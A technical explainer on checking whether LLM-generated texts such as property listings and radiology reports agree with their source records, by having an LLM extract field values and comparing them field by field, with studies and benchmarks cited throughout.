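# Scoring the faithfulness of generated text by extracting attributes with an LLM and matching them to source facts

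## What the method measures and where it came from

Language models write many short texts from structured data, such as a property listing from a database row, a clinical note from a patient record, or a match report from a table of statistics. These texts can read well and still get the facts wrong, and people cannot check every one by hand. One way to automate the check has two stages. First, a second language model reads the text and fills in a fixed form with one entry for each kind of fact, such as the price or the date. Then a rule or another model compares each entry with the known value, and the results are combined into a score.

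LLM-as-judge means using a large language model (LLM) to grade a text. In the simplest version, the single judge prompt, the model receives the source and the text in one call and returns an overall verdict. Each step of the two-stage method is a narrower task, and anyone who doubts the score can look up which entry lowered it.

### Faithfulness and truth

The score measures faithfulness, which is how well a generated text agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a database gives a flat's rent as €1,450, but the landlord raised it last week. A listing with the old rent is still faithful, and correcting the rent would make it unfaithful. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, applied this convention when human raters graded models' answers to questions. They required the raters to treat the recorded answer as true even where it was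 out of date.

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with one summary by a journalist and four by neural systems, and had three annotators mark every part of a summary that the article did not support. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material from the article, such as a system's description of Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks. For example, one system and the journalist both dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

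Additions of this second kind appeared in 63 to 72 per cent of each system's summaries and in 73 per cent of the journalists' own. The journalists' additions were presumably true, while over 90 per cent of the systems' were false. Those systems and their error rates are long out of date, but the distinction has lasted. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept a true addition if it made for a better summary. A letting agency has less freedom to do so, because if a listing promises something the agency never recorded, nobody there has checked it.

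How an evaluation treats such a case depends on the reference it uses. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this answer as a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. They therefore want every evaluation to specify its reference "world" (which can be a database), the part of it that the model could see, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and only a false claim counts as a hallucination. Under that definition, a statement about something the record leaves blank does not count as a hallucination, although the annotators of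 the BBC summaries would have marked it as one. A scoring method has to handle these statements somehow, and giving them their own verdict is the easiest way to keep that decision visible.

The choice of standard moves the numbers a great deal. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers by three small models to general-knowledge questions and compared human labels with those of seven LLM judges. They define two standards:

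- Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if the reference does not support even one of its claims.
- Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false.

A correct answer with a true extra detail fails by the first standard but passes by the second, which the human labels followed. Agreement with those labels was measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). When the judge GPT-5.4 used a faithfulness-style prompt, kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. With a factual-correctness prompt, it was between 0.62 and 0.78. In 381 of the 385 disagreements under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 failed an answer that the human labeller had passed. A control experiment with the smaller GPT-5-mini showed that the gain came from the change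 of standard, while extra structure in the prompt made no detectable difference.

Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed on the same two prompts, going from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. It apparently treated the looser wording of the first prompt as a question about truth. Nobody had labelled the answers for faithfulness, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 is a poor judge of it. They do show that a grade is hard to interpret until someone has specified the standard, and that two capable models can otherwise apply different ones. Faithfulness is the right standard for a text written from a record, and it needs to be stated explicitly.

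### The parts of the pipeline

An invented flat will serve to introduce the remaining terms. Its source record, the set of fields and known values against which the check runs, holds eight values that leave little to argue about: 2 bedrooms, 68 square metres, a rent of 1,450 euros a month, third floor, a deposit of 2,900 euros, no lift, available 1 February, energy rating D. It has no value for pets. Two more entries are descriptions by the agent who visited. The condition is "dated, needs redecorating" and the street is "busy, noisy by day". From this record a language model has written the following listing, also invented:

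> This charming two-bedroom flat of about 730 square feet is on the third floor, with a lift. Rent is €1,450 a month and the deposit is two months' rent. Pets are welcome. The flat is full of character and the street is lively.

The first stage uses a schema, which lists each field with its type and allowed values. Bedrooms takes a whole number, lift takes yes or no, and energy rating takes a letter. The schema includes a pets field, even though this record leaves it empty, so that the listing's sentence about pets can be recorded. A model called the extractor reads the listing and fills in the fields. It sees the schema but not the recorded values, so it cannot copy them, and it marks a field as "not stated" if the listing doesn't give a value.

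In the second stage a comparator, which can be a rule or a model, decides whether each extracted value agrees with the recorded one. The choice between rule and model follows from the kind of field. A hard field is one whose agreement a stated rule can settle, such as a price, a date or a name. On a soft field competent people can disagree: severity in a medical report, the condition of a flat, the tone of a description. The outcome for one field is its field verdict, and there are five:

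- **match**: the text and the record agree;
- **partial match**: the text conveys part of the recorded value;
- **contradiction**: the text gives a value that conflicts with the record;
- **omission**: the text does not state a recorded fact;
- **unsupported addition**: the text states something for which the record has no value.

For the flat, the two stages give this result:

| Field | Source record | Extracted from the listing | Field verdict |
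|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 2 | 2 | match |
| Floor area | 68 m² | about 730 sq ft | match, after conversion |
| Rent | €1,450 a month | €1,450 a month | match |
| Floor | third | third | match |
| Deposit | €2,900 | two months' rent | match, after multiplication |
| Lift | no | yes | contradiction |
| Available from | 1 February | not stated | omission |
| Energy rating | D | not stated | omission |
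| Pets | no value | welcome | unsupported addition |
| Condition | dated, needs redecorating | charming, full of character | needs judgement |
| Street | busy, noisy by day | lively | needs judgement |

A plain string comparison would miss two of the matches. The comparator has to convert 730 square feet to 67.8 square metres, treat the remaining difference as covered by "about", and multiply the rent by two. The last two rows are harder to judge. "Lively" arguably conveys the bustle of the street but omits the noise, which would make it a partial match. "Full of character" may be an agent's euphemism for old wallpaper, or it may contradict the record outright, and two estate agents could well disagree about which.

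If the building does have a lift but the agency forgot to enter it, the method still marks the lift as a contradiction. The error is in the record, and the method cannot detect it.

### From slot scripts to language models

Checking a text field by field is older than LLMs. Builders of data-to-text systems, which turn structured data into sentences, called a field a slot. In the mid-2010s they began to report a slot error rate, which is roughly the share of slots that a text adds, misses or gets wrong. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, credit the measure to Wen and colleagues (2015). To count the errors, someone had to write a slot aligner, a script that searches the text for wordings that can express each value.

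Dušek and colleagues wrote their script for the E2E dataset, a collection of restaurant descriptions by crowd workers, each paired with up to eight attributes such as price range and customer rating. It consisted of regular expressions (search patterns for text), which they tuned on the first 500 descriptions of the development set. Such scripts take a lot of work to write. For *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) spent dozens of hours on an aligner for restaurants, video games and multi-topic service dialogues. When two people checked the errors it had flagged in the output of neural systems, 95 to 100 per cent were real, depending on the dataset.

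Another line of work trained the extractor. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, evaluated generated reports of basketball games by pairing every team or player in a sentence with every number in it and using a classifier to predict how the two were related. From a sentence about a 103–95 defeat of the Miami Heat, it could recover the record "Miami Heat, 95, points". One of their measures was the share of these records that also appeared in the game's statistics. This was already the two-stage design of extracting facts and then matching them to the source. Its rationale, that pulling facts out of a document is much easier than writing a document that conveys them correctly, still holds. The extractor was over 90 per cent accurate on held-out data but found only about 60 per cent of the relations present, so it would have missed any errors in the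 rest. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) counts 11 studies that adopted these measures.

Free text has no accompanying table of statistics, so researchers who evaluated summaries of it extracted facts from both the source and the summary. In 2019, Goodrich and colleagues represented each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) explains that they scored a summary by precision, the share of its triples that the extractor also found in the source. Their first extractor took the relation from the words between subject and object, so the same fact could be extracted with different relations, which made triples hard to compare. According to the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), they solved this by switching to a fixed set of relations, so that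 two differently worded sentences both yielded "Hawaii, is the birthplace of, Obama". A schema likewise makes differently worded facts in a property listing comparable.

Triples also have the problem that subject and object can swap when a sentence changes from active to passive. SRLScore, the metric in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), replaces them with tuples of seven roles: agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. "Mueller" is the agent of "gave" in both the active and passive versions of a sentence. For each tuple from the summary, the metric finds the source tuple that best supports it. Support is a weighted sum of the similarities between corresponding roles, over only the roles that the summary tuple fills, so a summary isn't penalized for leaving out a date. The final score is the average support across the summary's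 tuples.

Across three datasets, the basic version of SRLScore had an average correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The other metrics built for factual consistency did about as well as SRLScore. The score averages only the summary's facts, so a fact that the summary never mentions cannot lower it. This suits summaries, which are supposed to leave things out, but not property listings, where a missing availability date is a fault.

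Radiology had its own rule-based tools, such as the CheXpert labeller, which Stanford researchers released in 2019. It applies hand-written rules to a chest X-ray report and marks each of 14 observations as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. Researchers could run it on a generated report and on the radiologist's own, then compare the labels. CLEAR, a later framework, uses a language model for the same job.

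All these rules work only if somebody foresaw the wording. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of the errors this causes. Dušek and Kasner ran each checker on two sets of expert-annotated restaurant descriptions, 400 written by versions of one neural system and 200 by people. The checker had to sort every text into one of four classes: correct, with an omission, with an addition, or with both. The E2E script was right on 99.5 per cent of the system's texts and 82.0 per cent of the human ones. A second hand-made aligner, built around keywords, fell from 99.5 to 68.5 per cent.

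Differences in wording can explain the drop, but an unfamiliar subject cannot, because the human texts came from the same corpus as the ones used for tuning the script. As Dušek and colleagues had pointed out, neural generators of that period favoured the most frequent phrasings. A modest list of patterns covers those, but people vary their wording more. On the human texts, the E2E script caught every faulty description, but 22 per cent of those it flagged were fine, as one would expect if its list lacked the wording of some correct statements. In another case, the script reported the family-friendly value as missing from a generated description that offered Chinese food "for all the family". A current model writing a property listing can vary its wording as freely as a person. For example, it can turn €2,900 into "two months' rent", a phrasing for which nobody will have written a pattern.

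Using a neural checker did not by itself solve the problem. Dušek and Kasner tested their own, a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it fell from 97.8 per cent on the system's texts to 60.0 on the human ones, a steeper drop than either script's. The arrival of LLMs that could paraphrase on instruction changed this. Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, use GPT-4 to reduce product reviews to pairs of one-word subject and one-word description, arguing that writing rules for every possible pattern is difficult and prone to error. In their example, "The car is not good, it is not fast at all" becomes "car, bad" and "car, slow", the same pairs as for "The car is bad, it is slow". Two standard similarity measures had put the first sentence closer to one that calls the car good and very fast than to the second. Four toy sentences are little evidence of accuracy,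 but they show how an LLM can handle variation in wording that a word list would miss.

*What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of criminal-court opinions, also found that rules alone were not enough. It began with rules for finding the passages in which a court establishes the facts, but the opinions' language has highly variable word forms, so listing all the words and combinations was hardly possible. The study then used Gemini Flash 2.0, guided to the right passages by phrases from the earlier rules. Unlike a regular expression, the model sometimes produced text that was not in the opinion, especially around special characters and rare legal terms, so the study added a step to align its output with the original.

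## Choosing the fields and building the source record

An extractor fills in only the fields listed in the schema, and a comparator can check them only against values in the source record. A good part of the score therefore depends on which fields and values are included before any text is scored.

### Writing a field

At a minimum, a schema entry has a name, a type and a plain-language description of what belongs in the field. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) use this form in *ExtractBench* to test how well commercial and open systems extract data from 370 business documents. To find entries that are too vague, they run several extraction systems from different model families on a draft schema and look at the disagreements. If more than one reading of a field is defensible, they tighten the description, for instance by adding other names for the field, the expected format or a warning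 about what not to confuse it with. If only one reading is defensible, they treat the disagreement as a model error. A letting agency could do the same with twenty old listings. If two extractors return floor areas of 68 and 74 square metres for the same flat, probably nobody has decided whether "floor area" includes the balcony.

A number needs a unit and usually other details. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines a financial fact as a value together with its entity, attribute, unit, period, polarity (debit or credit, for example) and evidence. The fact is correct only if every applicable part agrees. By this standard, a rent entry of "1,450" must also specify that the amount is in euros and per month, and whether it covers heating.

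Some fields have several correct values, and the schema's author has to mark whether the text must give all of them or only one. If a flat has both gas heating and a wood stove, a listing that mentions only one has omitted a fact. If a paper exists as a preprint and as a journal article, a citation of either is valid. Zhang and colleagues treat ambiguous fields the second way, storing a list of accepted readings and crediting a match with any of them.

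For the invented flat, part of the schema might look like this:

| Field | Type and allowed values | Unit or scope | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | amount | euros a month, without heating | exact, after conversion |
| Floor area | number | square metres, without balcony | within 2 per cent |
| Lift | yes or no | the building | exact |
| Heating | one or more of: gas, electric, district, wood | the flat | same set, in any order |
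| Parking fee | amount, or "not applicable" | euros a month | exact |
| Condition | free text | the interior on the day of the visit | a model decides |

### A comparison rule for each field

The last column belongs in the schema because no single comparison rule suits every field. Exact matching would reject "ABC Corp" where the record has "ABC Corporation", but a rule that allows small spelling differences would accept a ten-digit contract number with one wrong digit. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name above, therefore includes a comparison rule in every field.

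The benchmark has 35 documents: company filings, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and sports results. The schemas range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the filings, and there are 12,867 values to check when each list item is counted separately. The benchmark tests extraction from existing documents rather than generated texts, but both tasks compare an extracted value with a known one.

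Identifiers, counts and yes/no values must match exactly, and categories must match except for capitalization. Amounts may differ by up to 0.1 per cent. Text prone to typing errors must have a similarity of at least 0.8, based on the number of single-character edits. For free text, a language model decides whether two values mean the same thing, and the schema's author can add instructions for a particular field, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equal. An expert in credit agreements can therefore change the standard for a field without changing the program.

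Other projects use different matching rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on normalized dates and their lists of accepted readings, with no numeric tolerance and no language model as a judge. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a case study on research into intercropping (growing crops together in one field), accepts numbers within 2 per cent. If the record has a yield of 5.00 tonnes and the extractor returns 5.04, the value passes in the intercropping study and fails under both other schemes. This difference alone makes scores from different schemas hard to compare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* asks for versioned rules and warns against choosing a tolerance after looking at the errors.

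*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only two groups of fields. The data come from 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading, with about 43 fields per document. Dates and amounts must match exactly. For event descriptions and summaries, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector). A text counts as correct if the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference's is at least 0.6, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

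A document's accuracy is the share of correct fields among those that both the model and the reference filled in. This equals the average of the accuracies for exact and semantic fields, weighted by the number of fields in each group. If 18 of 20 exact fields and 7 of 10 semantic fields are correct, the accuracy is 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent. A separate completeness rate covers fields that the model left empty.

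A description that passes the similarity threshold counts as much as a correct date, although the evidence that it is correct is much weaker. Similarity measures like this one respond to shared topic and wording as well as to agreement, which is why the toy sentence about a slow car scored close to one that praised its speed. "The defendant knew of the merger" and "the defendant did not know of the merger" contradict each other but share nearly all their words. For fields like these, it would probably be better to have a model read both values and decide whether they agree.

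Fields range from hard to soft, though it is convenient to sort them into two groups. For a conference paper's venue, a list of aliases can match "NeurIPS" to "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems", since both refer to the same proceedings. But a workshop at NeurIPS is a different venue, and a rule that only searches for the name would wrongly count it as a match. A floor area is a number, but it still needs a decision about rounding. A listing that turns 68 square metres into "about 70" is off by 2.9 per cent, which fails a 2 per cent tolerance even though few tenants would mind the difference.

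Job titles are a softer field. "Software engineer" and "software developer" usually mean the same job, "engineer" and "senior engineer" don't, and whether a "head of product" is a "product director" depends on the company. The same field can also be hard or soft depending on how the text is worded. A cancer stage is hard if the text gives the code. If the record has IIIA and the note has III, a rule can call that a partial match. If the note has "advanced disease", somebody with medical training has to decide whether that is close enough.

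The schema's author can often make a field easier to compare objectively by adding an alias list, a rounding rule or a short scale of allowed values. This helps where the rule reflects a real convention. Turning "dated, needs redecorating" into a 2 on a five-point scale makes the comparison trivial, but there can still be disagreement about which number to assign.

### Empty fields

An empty cell in a database row can mean that the value is unknown, that it is "none", or that the field does not apply. Suppose the listing offers parking for €50 a month. If the agency never recorded anything about parking, the fee is unknown and the statement is an unsupported addition. If the record shows that the flat has no parking space, the fee is "not applicable" and the listing contradicts the record. "None" is a recorded value, so a listing can omit it, but failing to mention an unknown value is not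 an omission. For example, the invented flat's building has no lift, and a listing that did not mention this would leave out a recorded fact.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that have a value, fields explicitly marked as empty (null) and fields absent from the output. When the known answer is a value and the field is absent, they record an omission. When the known answer is null and the model supplies a value, they record a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues treat an absent field as null and give credit if the known answer is also null. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* scores a comparison 0 if one or both values are missing.

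The way empty fields are scored can change the result substantially. A text might say nothing about the four empty fields in a ten-field record and get three of the other six right. It would score 70 per cent if the blanks count as correct, 50 if they are excluded from the score, and 30 if they count as 0. Excluding them seems the most sensible choice for checking generated text, as long as a statement about a blank field still counts as an unsupported addition. Empty fields are common enough to need a rule, since nearly one in ten key fields was empty in the insider-trading documents of Yu and colleagues.

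### Fixed fields or free claims

With a schema, the evaluator decides in advance which facts to check, and any others go unchecked. If the listing describes the flat as "five minutes from the station" but the schema has no field for transport, the extractor won't record the claim, so the score won't drop even if the station is invented.

The usual alternative is to have a model split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one fact, and check each claim against the source. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, made this approach popular. The approach covers whatever the text contains, but the number and size of the claims depend on the model and prompt used to split the text.

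*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the method of splitting text into claims affects the score. A language model rewrote doctors' answers to 300 medical questions on Reddit, adding explanations and some sympathy. FActScore extracted an average of 28.6 claims from each rewritten answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. A model then checked the claims against the doctors' original answers and found support for 80.9 per cent of FActScore's claims, 93.4 per cent of MedScore's and 94.4 per cent of VeriScore's. The checking model and the original answers were the same for all three methods, so the spread of more than 13 points came from the splitting. Part of the spread reflects lost material, because VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers and its average excludes them.

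Very small claims tend to lose the conditions stated in the original text. For example, FActScore extracted the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence that only said the patient might get a referral to a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. When Huang and colleagues examined the claims from three answers by hand, they judged 19 per cent of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 72 per cent of the 39 claims from their own method. Three answers are a tiny sample, and the researchers' definition of a valid claim also excludes remarks such as expressions of sympathy. Repetition distorts the score as well, because an error that appears in four overlapping claims counts four times, whereas it would count once in a schema.

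Fixed fields can also strip away context and lower accuracy, as Dey and Collomosse (2026) found in *The Warrant Gap*. They studied fact-checking, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. They compared a direct prompt with a version that divided the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, looked for evidence for each slot the claim used, and combined the results. On 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of mostly short factual claims, the slots cut accuracy from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent for Gemma2-9B and from 88.2 to 64.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Across three small open models and four datasets, the slots did worse than the direct prompt in ten of twelve combinations.

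Dey and Collomosse blame the slot frame rather than decomposition itself, because when they tried atomic claims instead, the largest loss in any combination was 7.4 points, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER rose to 93.3 per cent. Atomic splitting leaves a short claim whole if it holds a single fact, but the slot frame breaks it into pieces that mean little on their own. For example, if the claim were "The bridge opened in 1932" and the evidence were that the bridge's architect died in 1932, separate searches for the bridge and the year would both succeed, even though nothing supports the opening date.

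Checking the evidence against the whole claim before giving the verdict recovered 53 per cent of the accuracy lost in those ten combinations. Dey and Collomosse still kept the slots, because their later rules and error categories depend on which slot each piece of evidence belongs to, and a free list of claims doesn't record that. Field verdicts also require each piece of evidence to be tied to a field.

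A schema for property listings is less prone to this problem than a six-slot frame for arbitrary claims, since its fields fit the subject and each has a known value. But a field called "date" or "amount" would reintroduce the problem, because a listing can contain several dates and amounts. Names like "available from" and "monthly rent without heating" specify which one is meant. A reasonable compromise for material outside the schema is one extra field that collects all other factual statements as free claims, so that somebody will see them even though they have no recorded value to match.

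### Errors in the answer key

A database row used as the source counts as correct by definition, but a text or recording first has to be turned into a list of known values. For a clinical note, somebody has to make that list from the conversation the note is based on, and any mistake they make ends up in the answer key.

Known values can be wrong or incomplete if they are taken from a document that a professional has already written from the same source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts. The consultations were simulated and came from two public collections, PriMock57 from Britain and ACI-Bench from the United States. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient's case. The mean was 10.7 per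 note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common kind. Others included plain errors, statements without support in the transcript, and hedged remarks recorded as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100 per cent figure is partly due to a strict standard. A single language model did the auditing, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design, so a clinician may have had good reason to skip many of the missing facts. Brevity does not explain the other material discrepancies, of which there are 256 in the 53 PriMock57 notes, or almost five per note, and three per note in ACI-Bench.

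Now suppose that a new note is perfectly faithful to the conversation, and score it against such a key. Each kind of flaw turns a correct passage into a fault:

| Flaw in the key | Verdict on the correct text |
|---|---|
| A fact is missing | unsupported addition |
| A value is wrong | contradiction |
| An entry has no basis in the conversation | omission |
| A hedged remark appears as certain | partial match or contradiction |

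If the key has wrong values in three of its 30 fields, a perfect note scores at most 90 per cent, while a note that repeats the key's mistakes can score 100. The risk is greater if the same model helped to build the key and wrote the note, since it may well make the same mistake twice.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many answers are wrong in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark that tests whether models can compute medical scores, such as a patient's risk of readmission, from a written case. For the original answers, GPT-4 extracted the patient's details and scripts did the arithmetic. Many people would build a source record from free text the same way today. Ye and colleagues had a newer model, with web search and a code tool, recompute each answer five times without seeing the original,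 and they kept a result if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27 per cent of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the case. Frontier models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

The corrected key also had flaws. Physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and their answers matched the new key in 74 per cent of cases and the old one in 20 per cent.

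Careful answer keys take a lot of expert time. Ferguson and colleagues report 67.9 hours of annotation for their 35 documents, with 56 of those hours spent on seven company filings. Yu and colleagues had two trained annotators work independently on each of more than 900 cases, and a third settled the differences. Having people check only the doubtful entries takes less time. Zhang and colleagues provisionally accept a value when all their extraction systems return it. They send contested values for review, and a person decides any that remain in doubt. They choose systems from different model families because related ones share mistakes, though even unrelated systems can agree on a wrong answer. They also recheck entries in finished keys when many systems return a different value.

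It also helps to store the supporting passage with each value. Fox and colleagues replaced the clinicians' notes as the answer key with fact sheets that they built from the transcripts. Each entry contains one fact and a short verbatim quotation that supports it, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check the key as quickly as the generated text.

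## Extracting field values from the generated text

Once the schema and the source record exist, the extractor reads the generated text and fills in the schema's fields. Current models can easily extract most fields from a short text such as a property listing. The extractor's design matters most when the text omits a fact, hedges it or gets it wrong, because a poorly designed extractor can hide the faults the check is meant to find.

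### From text to completed form

The extractor should receive the whole text. With a long document, a program first has to select the passages to send, and this step can cause more errors than the reading itself. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tested the extraction of entries such as the parties, effective date and governing law from a public collection of more than 500 contracts annotated by legal experts. They measured F1, which balances the share of extracted values that are correct against the share of correct values that the system found (1 is perfect). One model that could read only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per contract scored 0.66 with ordinary passage selection and 0.94 when they used the known answers to help pick the passages, so most of its errors came from passage selection. A listing or a clinical note usually fits into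 one call, which removes this problem.

The prompt tells the model how to treat the text. For the flat listing, it might read:

> Fill in each field using only the text below. Copy numbers and units as they appear. Do not convert, calculate or correct anything. If the text does not mention a field, answer "not stated". For each value, copy the full sentence that supports it.

Because the extractor is told not to calculate, arithmetic is left to the comparator, where a program can do it reliably. Han and Jalagam had good results from asking models to reason step by step, especially about dates and payments that must be calculated. In their printed example, a contract has no explicit end date, so the model adds 50 days to 2 February 2024 and gets 24 March. They present this as correct, but 2024 was a leap year, so the answer is 23 March. If the extractor had returned "50 days after the effective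 date", an ordinary date function could have calculated the end date.

The model must return its answer in a form that a program can read. Tool calling is one way to do this. The developer describes a function with typed parameters, and the model replies with values for those parameters instead of prose. Han and Jalagam tried tool calling on a set of leases with more than 40 fields each. F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, and stayed at 0.36 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models date from 2024. Newer ones follow a format more reliably, but a correctly formatted answer can still contain a wrong value.

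A rigid format can cause errors. The sample definition in the Box study requires an effective date, entered as a date, so a model that reads a contract without one must break the format or make up a date. Every field therefore needs "not stated" as an allowed answer, separate from "no" and "not applicable". The field for the lift, for example, needs "yes", "no" and "not stated". A text can also be vague, as when a listing allows pets "by arrangement", and the form needs a place to record that too, such as a second entry for how certain the statement is.

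With a supporting quotation for each value, part of the completed form for the flat looks like this:

| Field | Value | Supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | about 730 square feet | "This charming two-bedroom flat of about 730 square feet is on the third floor, with a lift." |
| Lift | yes | the same sentence |
| Deposit | two months' rent | "Rent is €1,450 a month and the deposit is two months' rent." |
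| Pets | welcome | "Pets are welcome." |
| Available from | not stated | none |

A program can search the listing for each quotation, which catches cases where the model made up both a value and its evidence. The search should ignore line breaks and markup, because models don't always copy text exactly. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 67 veterinary questions and quoted passages from up to ten journal articles per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the cited lines exactly in 93 per cent of its quotations, the highest share, and Mistral Small 4 in 42 per cent, the lowest. Most of the inexact quotations differed only in formatting or paraphrased the article faithfully, though Mistral Small 4 fabricated over 14 per cent of its quotations. A model should be less likely to misquote a 60-word listing than ten articles, but a failed match should still lead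 to another attempt before anyone discards the value.

The search shows only that the quoted words are in the text. If a report contains "No pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung), the word "pneumothorax" alone would pass as evidence that the patient has one, so the prompt requires the full sentence. Another rule requires every digit and unit in the extracted value to occur in the quotation.

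The program then checks that the form has every field, that each value has the right type or comes from the allowed list, and that the quotations pass their check. If any check fails, it sends the text to the LLM again with a description of the fault. After two or three failures, it should mark the field as "extraction failed" rather than "not stated", which would wrongly record an omission in the text.

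Han and Jalagam instead retry when the first attempt found no value for some fields. Their second prompt includes the values already found. One retry raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.81 for one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 for another. Retrying makes sense for contracts, which usually contain an effective date somewhere. In a generated text, an empty field may be a real omission, and asking again makes the model more likely to invent a value. Retrying only the values that disagree with the record would also be a mistake, because it would correct misreadings that lowered the text's score and leave those that raised it.

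### CLEAR: thirteen conditions and six attributes

*CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most detailed extractors of this kind, for chest X-ray reports. Like the CheXpert labeller, CLEAR processes both the generated report and the radiologist's own. The values it extracts from the radiologist's report serve as the source record.

The first prompt covers presence, the first attribute. It lists 13 conditions, including pneumonia, fractures and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and asks whether the report indicates each one as positive, negative or unclear. For each positive condition, five more prompts cover one attribute each, so a report with four positive conditions takes 21 calls. The questions about first occurrence, change and severity are multiple choice. For location and recommendation, the model extracts a list of phrases, such as "left mid lung atelectasis"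 (atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung). All five prompts allow "N/A". The location prompt also contains example terms for each condition, which two radiologists reviewed, and notes on what to leave out, such as mentions of a device that has been removed.

To test the extractor, Jiang and colleagues made CLEAR-Bench from 100 real reports. Three radiologists independently labelled the presence of every condition from the text alone. They settled most disagreements by majority vote and discussed the 32 of 1,300 labels that had no majority. For the other five attributes, the radiologists started from answers generated by GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They rated each answer as correct (1), partially correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and rewrote those that were not fully correct.

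On positive findings, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.81 across the 13 conditions, compared with 0.67 for the rule-based CheXpert labeller and 0.70 for CheXbert, a trained classifier. The advantage was smaller when all labels were pooled, which gave common conditions more weight, with GPT-4o at 0.93, CheXpert at 0.89 and CheXbert at 0.90. On negative findings, GPT-4o without examples did worse than both older tools, with a pooled F1 of 0.82 against about 0.95.

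The low score on negatives seems largely due to labelling conventions. Radiologists often leave negative findings implicit. For example, "lungs are clear" rules out several conditions without naming them, and a model has to know whether to label these as negative or unclear. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 550 labelled reports raised its F1 on negatives from 0.71 to 0.95 and left its F1 on positives almost unchanged. Five examples in the prompt raised the larger Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.92 to 0.96. A schema for property listings has similar ambiguities, such as whether "unfurnished" implies no washing machine, which a few worked examples in the prompt can settle.

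The radiologists' average ratings for the other attributes were as follows:

| Attribute | Form of the answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | current, previous or N/A | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Change | improving, stable, worsening, mixed or N/A | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Severity | mild, moderate, severe, mixed or N/A | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Location | list of phrases | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Recommendation | list of phrases | 0.94 | 0.40 |

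GPT-4o's severity labels exactly matched the final answer key 67 per cent of the time, and Llama's did 49 per cent of the time. The models did worse at choosing severity from a short list than at extracting phrases. Copying "left lower lobe" takes little interpretation, but choosing between "mild" and "moderate" requires the model to translate the radiologist's wording into someone else's scale.

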